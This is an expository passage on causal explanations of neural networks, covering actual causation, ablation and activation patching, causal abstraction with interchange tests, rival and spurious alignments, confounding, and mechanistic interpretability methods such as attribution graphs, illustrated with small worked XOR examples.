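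Erasmus and colleagues apply the older version to the mammogram network. They count feeding in the image and the operations of each layer as causal processes, and the signals between neurons as causal interactions. Páez denies that numbers can literally play these causal roles, but the proposal might still pick out the right neurons. The small XOR network, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) and y = h1 - 2\*h2, is a convenient way to test this.

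Suppose both inputs are 0 and someone marks the first by raising it to 0.5. Then h1 and y both rise to 0.5, but h2 stays at 0 because 0.5 - 1 is still negative. The mark reaches the output only through h1. Tracing signals is therefore more informative than listing everything that took part, since it shows which routes don't transmit a change on a particular input.

### The relevance objection

A signal can get through without affecting the result. Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, describes a pool player who chalks her cue and hits the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into a pocket. The cue gives the cue ball momentum and a spot of blue chalk, and the ball carries both marks to the eight ball. A map of the processes and interactions shows the cue, the two balls and their collisions, but it doesn't show that the eight ball went in because of the momentum, not the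 chalk. Appealing to conserved quantities doesn't solve the problem, because the cue ball also carries electric charge and angular momentum, which are equally irrelevant to where the eight ball goes.

A list of the neurons that took part is an even worse explanation. In the digit classifier, every pixel and every layer 1 neuron takes part in computing every output. If the network labels an image as a 7, the same pixels and neurons also took part in computing the score for 4, so listing them can't explain why the answer was 7 rather than 4.

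Dowe tried to answer the objection by requiring a tighter connection between cause and effect. Suppose a rolling steel ball picks up an electric charge and then hits another ball. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no interaction along the way links the ball's charge to its momentum, so on Dowe's account the charging is not causally connected to the collision. This might help with steel balls but not with networks, because every signal in a network is a number and each neuron adds its incoming signals together, so there are no separate quantities to tell apart.

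Tracing signals can also miss neurons that matter. Consider three neurons connected like this:

```
b = ReLU(1 - a)
y = ReLU(1 - b)
```

If a is 1, then b is 0 and y is 1. If a is 0, then b is 1 and y is 0. The output depends on a, but when a is active, b sends nothing to y. Philosophers call this double prevention, because a prevents b from preventing y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example of a catapult held back by a catch. Releasing the catch transfers no energy to the rock, yet most people would say that whoever released the catch caused the rock to fly. Dowe takes the opposite view in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, which is subtitled "Why Preventers and Omissions are not Causes".

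Erasmus and colleagues seem to mean more by "passed on a signal" than "took part", because they say that a neuron with a threshold may send no signal at all. If b's output of 0 counted as a signal, every neuron would send one on every input, and the phrase would lose that stronger meaning.

Erasmus and colleagues considered Woodward's account, in which an explanation shows what would have been different. They set it aside because it holds that explanations should be "deeper or more satisfying", and they think a phenomenon can be explainable even if its explanation satisfies no one. Páez replies that a counterfactual account would suit networks better, since it doesn't need physical processes. Erasmus and colleagues' objection also doesn't apply to the basic test of whether y changes when someone changes a, because the result is a fact about the network whether or not anyone finds it satisfying.

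### Making a difference

Researchers use structural equations to say exactly what would have been different. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) defines a causal model with two sets of variables, exogenous and endogenous. Factors outside the model fix the values of the exogenous variables. Each endogenous variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. An intervention that sets X to x replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

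In a causal model, the right side of an equation determines the left, but the left does not determine the right. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, compare the equals sign to an assignment in a computer program.

Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a network already has this form. The inputs are exogenous, and the activations and output are endogenous. In the XOR network, setting h2 to 0 means replacing its equation with h2 = 0 and keeping the equations for h1 and y.

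The table shows what happens on each input:

| Input | h1 | h2 | y normally | y with h2 set to 0 | y with h2 set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | -2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | -1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

On the input (1, 1), setting h2 to 0 moves the output y from 0 to 2, so the activation of h2 made a difference. On (1, 0), setting h2 to 0 changes nothing because it was already 0. But h2 is still relevant there, since setting it to 1 lowers y from 1 to -1, which shows that the output was 1 partly because h2 was inactive.

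Some philosophers think causation itself involves comparisons like this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems right to say that Paul's smoking a pack a day rather than not at all caused his lung cancer, but wrong to say that his smoking one pack rather than two caused it. Similarly, on (1, 0), h2 being 0 rather than 1 caused y to be 1 rather than -1.

That statement is true, but it describes a state the network never enters without intervention. The two middle neurons add up the same inputs, so whenever h1 is 1, h2 is 0. The intervention on (1, 1) is also artificial, since no input makes the output higher than 1. Both experiments show what the wiring does, but only the one on (1, 1) shows h2's function of canceling h1.

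Difference-making is not always selective. A user might ask why a neuron in layer 1 of the digit classifier has an activation of exactly 3.2. Changing almost any pixel would change that activation slightly, so nearly all 784 pixels count as causes again. A question about the label is easier to answer, because most small changes to the pixels leave the label the same. The user would still need to say how large a change to consider, and for some images, changing any one pixel may not be enough to change the label.

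Several links that each make a difference may also have no combined effect. The alternative XOR network has h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 - x1) and y = h1 + h2. Changing the input from (1, 0) to (0, 1) turns h1 off and h2 on. Whichever neuron is active is responsible for the output, since setting it to 0 would make y = 0. But y is 1 for both inputs, so the change has no effect on y, which someone tracing the links one at a time could easily miss.

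### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers intervene on networks mainly by ablation and activation patching. To ablate a neuron or a larger component, they replace its activation with a fixed value, such as zero or its average over many inputs. To patch a component, they record its activation on one input and insert that activation while the network processes a different input. In both cases the rest of the network computes as usual.

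The result depends on the replacement value. Here are three choices for h2 in the XOR network:

| Replacement for h2 | y on (1, 0), normally 1 | y on (1, 1), normally 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 2 |
| Its average over the four inputs, 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Its activation on the other of these two inputs | -1 | 2 |

On (1, 0), the three experiments suggest that h2 has no effect, a moderate effect or a large one. These results don't conflict, because each experiment tests something different. Setting h2 to zero tests what happens when the neuron is off. Setting it to its average tests what happens when its activation no longer depends on the particular input, although h2 never has that value, 0.25, on any of the four inputs. Patching tests what happens when this neuron alone responds as if the input were different. A claim that a neuron "matters" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher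 says what replaced its activation.

Researchers often start patching with a pair of inputs, one "clean" and one "corrupted", on which the network behaves differently. They copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted one and measure how much of the clean behavior returns. Asiaee writes the score like this:

```
recovery = (patched - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted)
```

Each term in the recovery formula is an output. Asiaee counts a recovery below 0 as 0 and a recovery above 1 as 1. Suppose the clean input is (1, 1), with output 0, and the corrupted input is (1, 0), with output 1. Copying h2 gives an output of -1 and a recovery of (-1 - 1) / (0 - 1) = 2, which counts as 1. Copying h1 gives an output of 2 and a recovery of (2 - 1) / (0 - 1) = -1, which counts as 0.

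Copying h2 alone overshoots the right answer by as much as the corrupted output missed it in the other direction. Only copying both neurons gives an output of 0. From the scores alone, a researcher could wrongly conclude that h2 is responsible for everything and h1 for nothing. They could avoid this mistake by looking at the raw outputs and by patching the neurons together as well as separately.

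### When another part takes over

Sometimes removing a component changes little because other components compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers, the parts of a language network that move information between words, and found that a later layer often made up for some of the loss. This happened even in networks trained without dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

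Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation in several families of networks after ablating single attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Part of it came from a final step that rescales the activations according to their overall size, which can make the remaining contributions larger when one is removed. Compensation therefore doesn't require a dedicated backup component.

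A network with a true backup shows the problem most simply:

```
a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(x - a)
y = a + b
```

Suppose the program returns "cat" whenever y is at least 1. If x is 1, a is 1, b is 0, and the label is "cat". Setting a to 0 raises b to 1 and leaves the label unchanged. The ablation suggests that a had nothing to do with the label, although a was the only neuron contributing to it.

Philosophers call this problem preemption. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though the breaking didn't depend on her throw. For this reason, Hall observes in *2 concepts of causation*, most philosophers who analyze causation counterfactually treat dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary.

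In 2001, Halpern and Pearl first proposed testing whether the bottle's breaking would have depended on Suzy's throw in other circumstances, such as if Billy had not thrown. This test correctly makes Suzy's throw a cause, but it would also make Billy's throw a cause, so they restricted which circumstances count. They revised the definition in 2005 after a counterexample, and other philosophers then found counterexamples to the new version.

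Halpern simplified the definition in 2015 by allowing other variables to be held only at the values they actually had. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set of other variables, if they had kept their actual values and X had been different, the outcome would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions. (X can stand for several variables at once.)

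Applying this requires a model with variables for the throws and for whether each rock hits the bottle. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses the rule that Billy's rock hits the intact bottle only if Billy throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit it. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle, whichever facts we hold fixed, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

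The same method works on the network with a backup. In the normal run, b was 0. Holding b at 0 while setting a to 0 gives y = 0, and the label is no longer "cat", so the activation of a was an actual cause of the label. The inactivity of b was not an actual cause, because setting b to 1 would only have raised y to 2.

*Causality Without Causal Models* points out that holding everything off one path at its actual value isolates the causation along that path, though it acknowledges that the idea looks ad hoc at first. Here, holding b at 0 isolates the direct path from a to y, even though removing a would have turned b on. An engineer can do this by recording b in a normal run and inserting the recorded value when she ablates a. If the output changes much more with b held fixed than with b free to change, b has been compensating for the loss of a.

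Holding activations fixed doesn't help when either of two active neurons is enough to produce the label. Suppose y = a + c, neurons a and c are both at 1, and the label again requires y to be at least 1. Removing either neuron leaves the label unchanged, even with the other held at its actual value, but removing both changes it. By Halpern's definition, the two activations together are the cause, and each is part of it. The same is true of a forest fire when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start it.

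In a large network, it is hard to know which components to hold fixed or remove together. Even the 30 neurons in the digit classifier's first layer form more than a billion possible groups. Researchers can test only a few of these groups, so failing to find a cause is weak evidence that none exists.

The answer also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern and Pearl accept that one event can cause another in one model and not in a closely related one, and think people should debate which is better. If the model of the bottle included the throws but not the hits, nothing in it would distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Similarly, an engineer who treated a and b as a single component could not discover that one was a backup for the other.

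### One output or many

Actual causation concerns a single event, such as one label on one image. Halpern contrasts the claim that David's 30 years of smoking caused his cancer with the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Halpern and Pearl also distinguish looking back at what caused an event from looking ahead to what could cause a change. A doctor investigating a wrong diagnosis needs to know what caused it, while an engineer deciding whether to remove a neuron from a network needs to predict the effect of removing it.

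The same experiment can support different answers to the two questions. In the XOR network, setting h2 to 0 raises the output by 2 on the input (1, 1) and has no effect on the other three inputs. The average effect is 0.5 if the four inputs are equally common. If (1, 1) made up only 1% of the inputs, the average would be 0.02, although the effect on (1, 1) would still be 2. A neuron's average effect is zero if it raises the score for "cat" on half the images and lowers it by the same amount on the rest.

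Joshi and colleagues argue that ablation and patching usually support claims about an average effect over a set of prompts. A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt is counterfactual, and they consider most such claims unverifiable without further controlled evidence.

Joshi and colleagues' warning seems too pessimistic for a claim about a specific activation. An engineer can run the same image through the same weights with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient again without the drug. As Asiaee notes, nothing else in the calculation is random. The warning is more convincing when the claim is about a concept. If someone says that a chatbot would have refused a request had it "recognized the danger", rerunning the prompt helps test the claim only if they know which change to the activations corresponds to recognizing danger.

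General claims require many runs and a clear statement of which inputs and interventions they cover. Asiaee gives a formula for the number of random tests needed to estimate the average of a score between 0 and 1 to within a chosen margin. Estimating it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 tests. The formula assumes that the researcher chose the number of tests in advance. If she keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, the stated confidence no longer holds. Asiaee recommends using wider intervals to account for repeated checking.

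## When a reconstructed causal model is correct

A neural network's equations form a complete causal model of it, but a large network has too many equations for a person to follow. Researchers therefore look for a model with a few understandable variables, and then have to find out whether it is correct.

A correct causal model must predict both the network's outputs and what happens when someone interferes with the calculation. Matching the outputs isn't enough, because the two XOR networks described earlier give the same four outputs through different calculations. A model of one network's steps would predict the other's outputs but be wrong about how it produces them.

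### Causal abstraction

In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined when one causal model is a simplified version of another, a relation known as causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this idea to say what it takes for a network, or a brain, to carry out a particular algorithm. Two translations connect a detailed model L to a simple model H. The translation τ turns a state of L, such as a full list of activations, into a state of H. The translation ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L if this holds for every intervention i that ω covers:

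```
τ(result of L after i) = result of H after ω(i)
```

Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simple model.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation doesn't specify where in the network each simple variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, adds an alignment, which gives each simple variable its own group of neurons, with no overlaps, and a rule for reading its value from their activations. In the alternative XOR network, for example, h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 - x1) are equal only when the two inputs are the same. The variable "the inputs are the same" can therefore correspond to the pair of neurons, though neither neuron determines it alone.

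Researchers can't try every possible intervention, so they mostly use interchange tests. They first patch activations in the AI system, using activations from a run on a second input (the donor). They then copy the corresponding variable in the simple model from its run on the donor, and check whether the system and the simple model give the same output. The share of tests in which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

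### Testing a model of the XOR network

The original XOR network has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) and y = h1 - 2\*h2. A simple model of it could have two variables:

```
A = at least one input is 1
B = both inputs are 1
answer = yes if A is true and B is false, otherwise no
```

Let A correspond to h1 and B to h2, with each variable true when its neuron's activation is above 0. Read the network's output as "yes" when y is above 0.5. If someone copies h1 from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1), y becomes 0 - 2 = -2, which means "no". In the simple model, A becomes false, B stays true, and the answer is also "no". Interchanges can produce six combinations of activations:

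| h1 | h2 | y | Network | A | B | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | false | false | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | true | false | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | yes | true | false | yes |
| 0 | 1 | -2 | no | false | true | no |
| 1 | 1 | -1 | no | true | true | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | no | true | true | no |

The model passes every test. Three of these combinations never occur without an intervention, so they can rule out models that ordinary runs cannot. Suppose the last line of the model were "yes if A and B differ". This rule gives the right answer for all four inputs, because B is never true when A is false. But it predicts "yes" when someone copies h1 from (0, 0) into (1, 1), while the network outputs "no".

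The result also depends on what we want to explain. If it is the exact value of y, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0, the model fails 12 of 32 tests, so its accuracy is 62.5%. There are 32 tests because there are 16 ways to choose an input and a donor (including the same input twice) and two neurons to copy. In one failed test, copying h1 = 1 from (1, 0) into (1, 1) gives y = -1, but the model predicts 0. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that interchange accuracy compares only outputs and ignores the simple model's variables and mechanisms. Here, h1 counts the inputs, whereas A can only be true or false, and reading y as "yes" or "no" hides this difference.

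*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) recommends sorting the inputs by where a model passes and fails, rather than reporting only one score. Here, all 12 failures pair (1, 1) with a different input, and the model passes every test on the other three inputs. This points to the missing distinction, since h1 is 2 only for (1, 1). Replacing A with the number of inputs that are 1, and the answer with that number minus twice B, would fix every failure, but the result would be the network's own equations in words. The simpler model works only because a yes-or-no answer is less demanding to explain.

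### A coarser model

A third model has just one variable, the number of inputs that are 1, and outputs "yes" if that number is 1. The variable corresponds to both neurons together, with activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) representing counts of 0, 1 and 2. Copying both neurons' activations from the run on input (1, 0) into the run on input (1, 1) gives y = 1, as the model predicts. The model passes all 16 tests, even when the exact value of y must match.

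The count model is compatible with the A-and-B model and is an abstraction of it. The count is 0 if both variables are false, 1 if only A is true, and 2 if both are true.

But the count model's success is weak evidence that the network counts. The middle layer has only these two neurons, so copying both always gives the donor's output. A model whose only variable was the answer would pass the same test. The A-and-B model specifies what each neuron contributes, so it could have failed in more ways.

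### Variables spread across neurons

Trained networks often represent a property as a direction across many neurons, so an alignment that matches variables to whole neurons may miss it. In a widely used method called distributed alignment search, researchers propose a simple causal model and use gradient descent to find combinations of activations that pass as many interchange tests as possible. They usually allow only linear combinations, which are weighted sums.

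In the XOR network, A can correspond to h1 - h2, which is 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise. B can still correspond to h2. To copy A alone, an engineer changes h1 - h2 to the donor's value and keeps h2 fixed. If A and B are treated as 0 or 1, the rule y = A - B now gives the exact output in all 32 tests.

However, a different model also passes all 32 tests. In this model, E stands for "exactly one input is 1" and corresponds to h1 - 2\*h2, while B still corresponds to h2. The rule is now y = E, so B has no effect.

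The two models differ on whether B affects the output because changing B alone means something different in each. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and an engineer raises h2 from 0 to 1. If she keeps h1 - h2 at 1, h1 must become 2, and y falls to 0. If she keeps h1 - 2\*h2 at 1, h1 must become 3, and y stays at 1. Both models' claims about B are true once the alignment is specified, but the model with E is a poor explanation because its first variable is already the output.

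### Rival models of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network, which they call identifiability. They counted two explanations as incompatible if both have the same purpose and simplify in the same way, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They used networks small enough to search almost exhaustively, and their main example computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

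They searched this network in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They removed every possible set of neurons and connections and found 85 remaining circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labeled the neurons in each circuit with logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 valid labelings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.
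- **Algorithm first.** They chose two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that matched the gates in interchange tests. They found 159 alignments that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

Wider networks had more explanations. When hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one labeled circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

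These numbers probably exaggerate the disagreement. If one layer computes "both inputs are 1" and the next passes the value on, alignments with either layer could be correct, yet Méloux and colleagues would count them as incompatible. A circuit that works by itself also may not be the one the full network relies on. In the earlier network with a backup, neuron b could produce the label "cat" when neuron a was removed, but neuron a produced it in the normal run. The algorithm-first results are harder to dismiss, because alignments for two different algorithms passed every interchange test on the complete network.

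Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe motion in different terms and make the same predictions. Someone who does want a unique explanation could choose the simplest, but in these experiments that criterion still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring a causal justification for leaving parts of the network out of an explanation.

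Sun and Toneva compare whole groups of networks to avoid having to choose one explanation. They treat two procedures as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. But researchers must locate a network's circuit before using this method, and if 85 circuits can each do the task, it is unclear which to choose.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed the limit on how complicated an alignment can be. They allowed any reversible function of a layer's activations, not just weighted sums. They then proved that every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task, as judged by interchange tests, if four further conditions hold:

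- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The reason is roughly that, if each input has its own activations, an alignment can map those activations to the value of any variable in the algorithm. An interchange may then create a new combination of values, which the alignment must map back to activations. With no limit on its complexity, the alignment can map them to activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires, so the match between network and algorithm comes almost entirely from the alignment.

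The XOR network doesn't meet the second condition, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations in its middle layer. No alignment could find the variable "the first input is 1" there. Most large networks probably do meet the condition, at least approximately. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the design used in most language networks, almost certainly meet it before training, ignoring rounding.

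They also tested how easily a computer can find such alignments. In one task, a network received four objects and had to decide whether the first two matched, whether the last two matched, and whether those two answers were the same. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate. Linear alignments with an algorithm that made these comparisons in order were much less accurate in the third layer than in earlier ones. Nonlinear alignments were nearly perfect in every layer and reached more than 80% accuracy even in an untrained network with random weights.

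Using sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the drink, Sutter and colleagues similarly found that nonlinear alignments matched a simple algorithm perfectly in untrained language networks. The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network can do the task.

Even nonlinear alignments stayed near 50% accuracy for an algorithm that stored the identity of the first object, perhaps because the program learning them was too small. In the sentence task, accuracy was also low when the test sentences used names that were not in the alignment's training data.

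Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a dilemma. Allowing only linear alignments assumes that networks represent information linearly, which may be false, but causal abstraction becomes trivial if any alignment is allowed. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in an alignment.

Geiger and colleagues reply that even a convoluted alignment shows how to control a network. They therefore accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that this always explains much, because people usually also want to know what will happen with new inputs. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If she does this by making the three comparisons, she should manage the same task with arrows once she can tell up from down. An alignment fitted to particular shapes and faces may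 not help predict what a network will do with arrows.

The failure on new names supports this reply. But ordinary test data is not enough to detect the problem, because Sutter and colleagues' alignments often worked on new examples of the same type, even in random networks. Researchers need to test an alignment on inputs that differ systematically from those used to find it.

### False variables in linear alignments

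The danger remains even if we allow only linear alignments. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language network with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

A linear alignment can combine the extra neuron with the verb direction. Let g be the neuron's activation, which is -1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let n be the activation along the verb direction. The network produces "are" when n is above 0. Both "The man" and "The woman" have n = -0.5, so the verb is "is". Suppose the alignment treats g + n as a single variable and divides any change in it equally between g and n. Copying this variable from "The woman" into "The man" raises g + n from -1.5 to 0.5, which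 adds 1 to each part. This makes n 0.5, so the verb becomes "are". The subject's gender therefore appears to control the verb, although the network never uses gender to choose it.

Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They proved that linear alignments can produce one whenever some direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They also found such a false link between gender and verbs in Pythia 1B, a language model.

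A parasite feature can support a plausible model as well as an implausible one, such as a model in which English verbs depend on gender. People often add 27 and 64 by adding the ones digits, carrying a 1, and adding the tens digits. Sutter and colleagues looked for a "carry" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets more than 99% of two-digit sums right. If such a variable exists, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. These interventions worked well with a linear alignment only slightly more flexible than the usual kind.

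Further tests suggested that the network did not use the variable to add. The alignment depended on a plane in the space of activations. One direction in the plane separated sums with a carry from sums without one. Moving along that direction did not change the answer, but moving at right angles to it did. Removing the plane lowered the network's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. This is not conclusive because, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, other components could have compensated, but it is a good reason to check whether the network needs a variable as well as whether changing the variable changes the output.

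### What a successful test supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks by the evidence they need. The activations in one layer of a chatbot might predict whether it will refuse a request without contributing to the refusal. If changing those activations makes refusals more or less frequent, the layer affects refusals under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the layer is *the* mechanism for refusal, or that the same change would work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals.

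The evidence often leaves a set of explanations that fit it equally well. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to describe that set rather than present one member as the discovery. In the XOR network, tests on whole neurons eliminate the rule "yes if A and B differ". If researchers also allow linear alignments, the models y = A - B and y = E both remain candidates.

An accuracy score also depends on the interventions used to measure it. Asiaee made smaller versions of a digit classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, then tested whether they still behaved like the original. Each test picked some of the remaining neurons at random and, in both the smaller version and the original, replaced their values with the ones they had on another image. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being replaced, the most faithful smaller version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time.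 With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%.

Asiaee also compared two ways to certify such a figure with 95% confidence while allowing for repeated checking. The method that accounts for how much the results vary needed 64 tests to certify agreement above 90% in the 10% case, while a simpler method that ignores the variation needed 1,141. The choice of method can also determine whether researchers can tell which of two explanations is better. In one comparison, two ways of shortening the network differed by 3.3 percentage points. The simpler method gave a margin of error of 6.7 points, too wide to separate them, while the other gave 1.6.

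Researchers who try many explanations and report the best one must correct for having had many chances to get a good score, for example by requiring stronger evidence for each candidate. But Asiaee's statistics can show only that a score is reliable, not that the simple model has the right variables, so a parasite feature could still receive a very precise certificate.

### Correct about the network, wrong about the world

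A causal model that describes a network correctly may still be wrong about the phenomenon the network predicts. *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, an earlier paper by Buijsman, discusses using models extracted from networks as hypotheses about the world. One example is a program that predicted the risk of death for patients with pneumonia. It gave patients who also had asthma a lower risk, because the hospital had sent them straight to intensive care. A model extracted from the program would correctly show that recording asthma lowers the predicted risk, but it would be dangerous to conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

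Suppose, for example, that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die on an ordinary ward, and that 15% of those with asthma would die there. The hospital sends patients with asthma to intensive care, where only 5% of them die. The program learns to predict a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for the others, which is accurate as long as the hospital keeps this policy. If doctors used these predictions to move asthma patients to the ordinary ward, three times as many of them would die.

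Buijsman calls the level of care a confounder, which normally means a common cause of two other variables. But the asthma led to the extra care, not the other way around, and the care improved survival, so asthma did lower the risk of death under the hospital's policy. It would be wrong to expect the same effect without the extra care.

In another of Buijsman's examples, hot weather is a true confounder because it increases both ice cream sales and drownings. A network could use sales to predict drownings, and a simple model with an arrow from sales to the prediction could pass every interchange test, even though closing the ice cream stands wouldn't prevent any drownings. Buijsman also mentions a climate network whose predictions violate the conservation of energy, so an accurate causal model of the network would violate it too.

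Networks can help to estimate real causal effects if researchers design the study for that purpose. One method, double machine learning, starts from two equations:

```
drownings = θ * sales + g(weather) + error
sales     = m(weather) + error
```

The number θ is the effect of sales on drownings. One network predicts sales from the weather and another predicts drownings from the weather. Researchers subtract these predictions from the actual figures and check whether days with unexpectedly high sales also have unexpectedly many drownings. If they don't, θ is about zero. This method works only if the researchers already know that weather might affect both sales and drownings, and have measured the weather.

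Researchers can also try to learn the direction of causation from data with a program. Buijsman describes one that compares networks built on different causal graphs and picks the graph whose network best imitates the data. For one pair of variables, it found the correct arrow in 54 of 100 runs and the reverse arrow in 35. Buijsman therefore treats a causal model extracted from a predictive network as a candidate to test by intervening in the world. Copying activations between runs can't replace that experiment, because it changes the prediction without affecting the patients or swimmers.

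## Causal models reconstructed from real networks

Researchers can use interchange tests to check a causal model of a network, but they must first propose one. For most of what a large network does, nobody knows beforehand which variables to look for. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should search for them the way biologists study an organism. Programmers design a network's architecture, but its parts acquire their functions during training, often in ways the programmers did not expect.

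### Studying a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook recommend three activities from the life sciences. Researchers decompose what a system does into smaller tasks, localize each task in some part of the system, and recompose the parts to see whether they work together as expected. People who study networks this way call their field mechanistic interpretability.

The main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves. For each neuron, the team generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They used these images to sort the neurons in the first five layers into families, such as detectors for lines, curves and color contrasts. Then they followed the weights backward from the curve detectors. Neurons near the input respond to edges at particular angles, later neurons combine these into lines and slight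 curves, and the curve detectors combine those. This description covers about 50,000 parameters.

The neurons might have been responding to particular curved objects rather than to curves in general, so the team tried artificial curves with different colors and fills. The neurons responded to those too. Finally, the team set the weights of a blank network by hand so that it followed the same steps, and it responded to test images much as InceptionV1 did. This is a strong test, because a network built without an important step would probably have responded differently. But it shows only that these steps are enough to detect curves, and InceptionV1 could be using others as well.

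Kästner and Crook argue that networks are easier to study than brains, because researchers know every weight and can carry out any experiment they like. They are replying to skeptics who point out that biologists still don't understand the brain after decades of work. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, responds to strict mechanists, who want an explanation to include every relevant part and object that descriptions of networks usually leave out the hardware. Rabiza answers that such descriptions are "mechanism sketches", which omit some physical details on purpose. That is reasonable for the hardware, but explanations of large networks also have unintentional gaps.

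### How to build an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for explaining why a language network produced a particular word. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

Language networks process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their attention layers move information between tokens, and their MLP layers process each token separately, using neurons like those in the digit classifier. Since many of these neurons are polysemantic, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the MLP layers' work with features instead. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes what goes into a layer and predicts what comes out. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

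```
features at layer k:          a_k = JumpReLU(E_k * x_k)
predicted output of layer m:  y_m = D_1m * a_1 + D_2m * a_2 + ... + D_mm * a_m
```

Here x_k is the input to layer k, and the E's and D's are weights that the transcoder learns. JumpReLU is like ReLU but also turns small positive numbers into 0. As with a sparse autoencoder, a penalty during training keeps most features at 0 on any given token.

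Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement network. For an 18-layer test network, the largest replacement had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and they copy the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. These corrections guarantee that the output exactly matches the original's on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two networks work in the same way.

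An attribution graph shows how the features in this corrected version affect each other and the output. The strength of a link is the first feature's activation times the weight between the two features. The same calculation could rank the digit classifier's 784 pixels, but a feature is more likely than a pixel to mean something to a reader.

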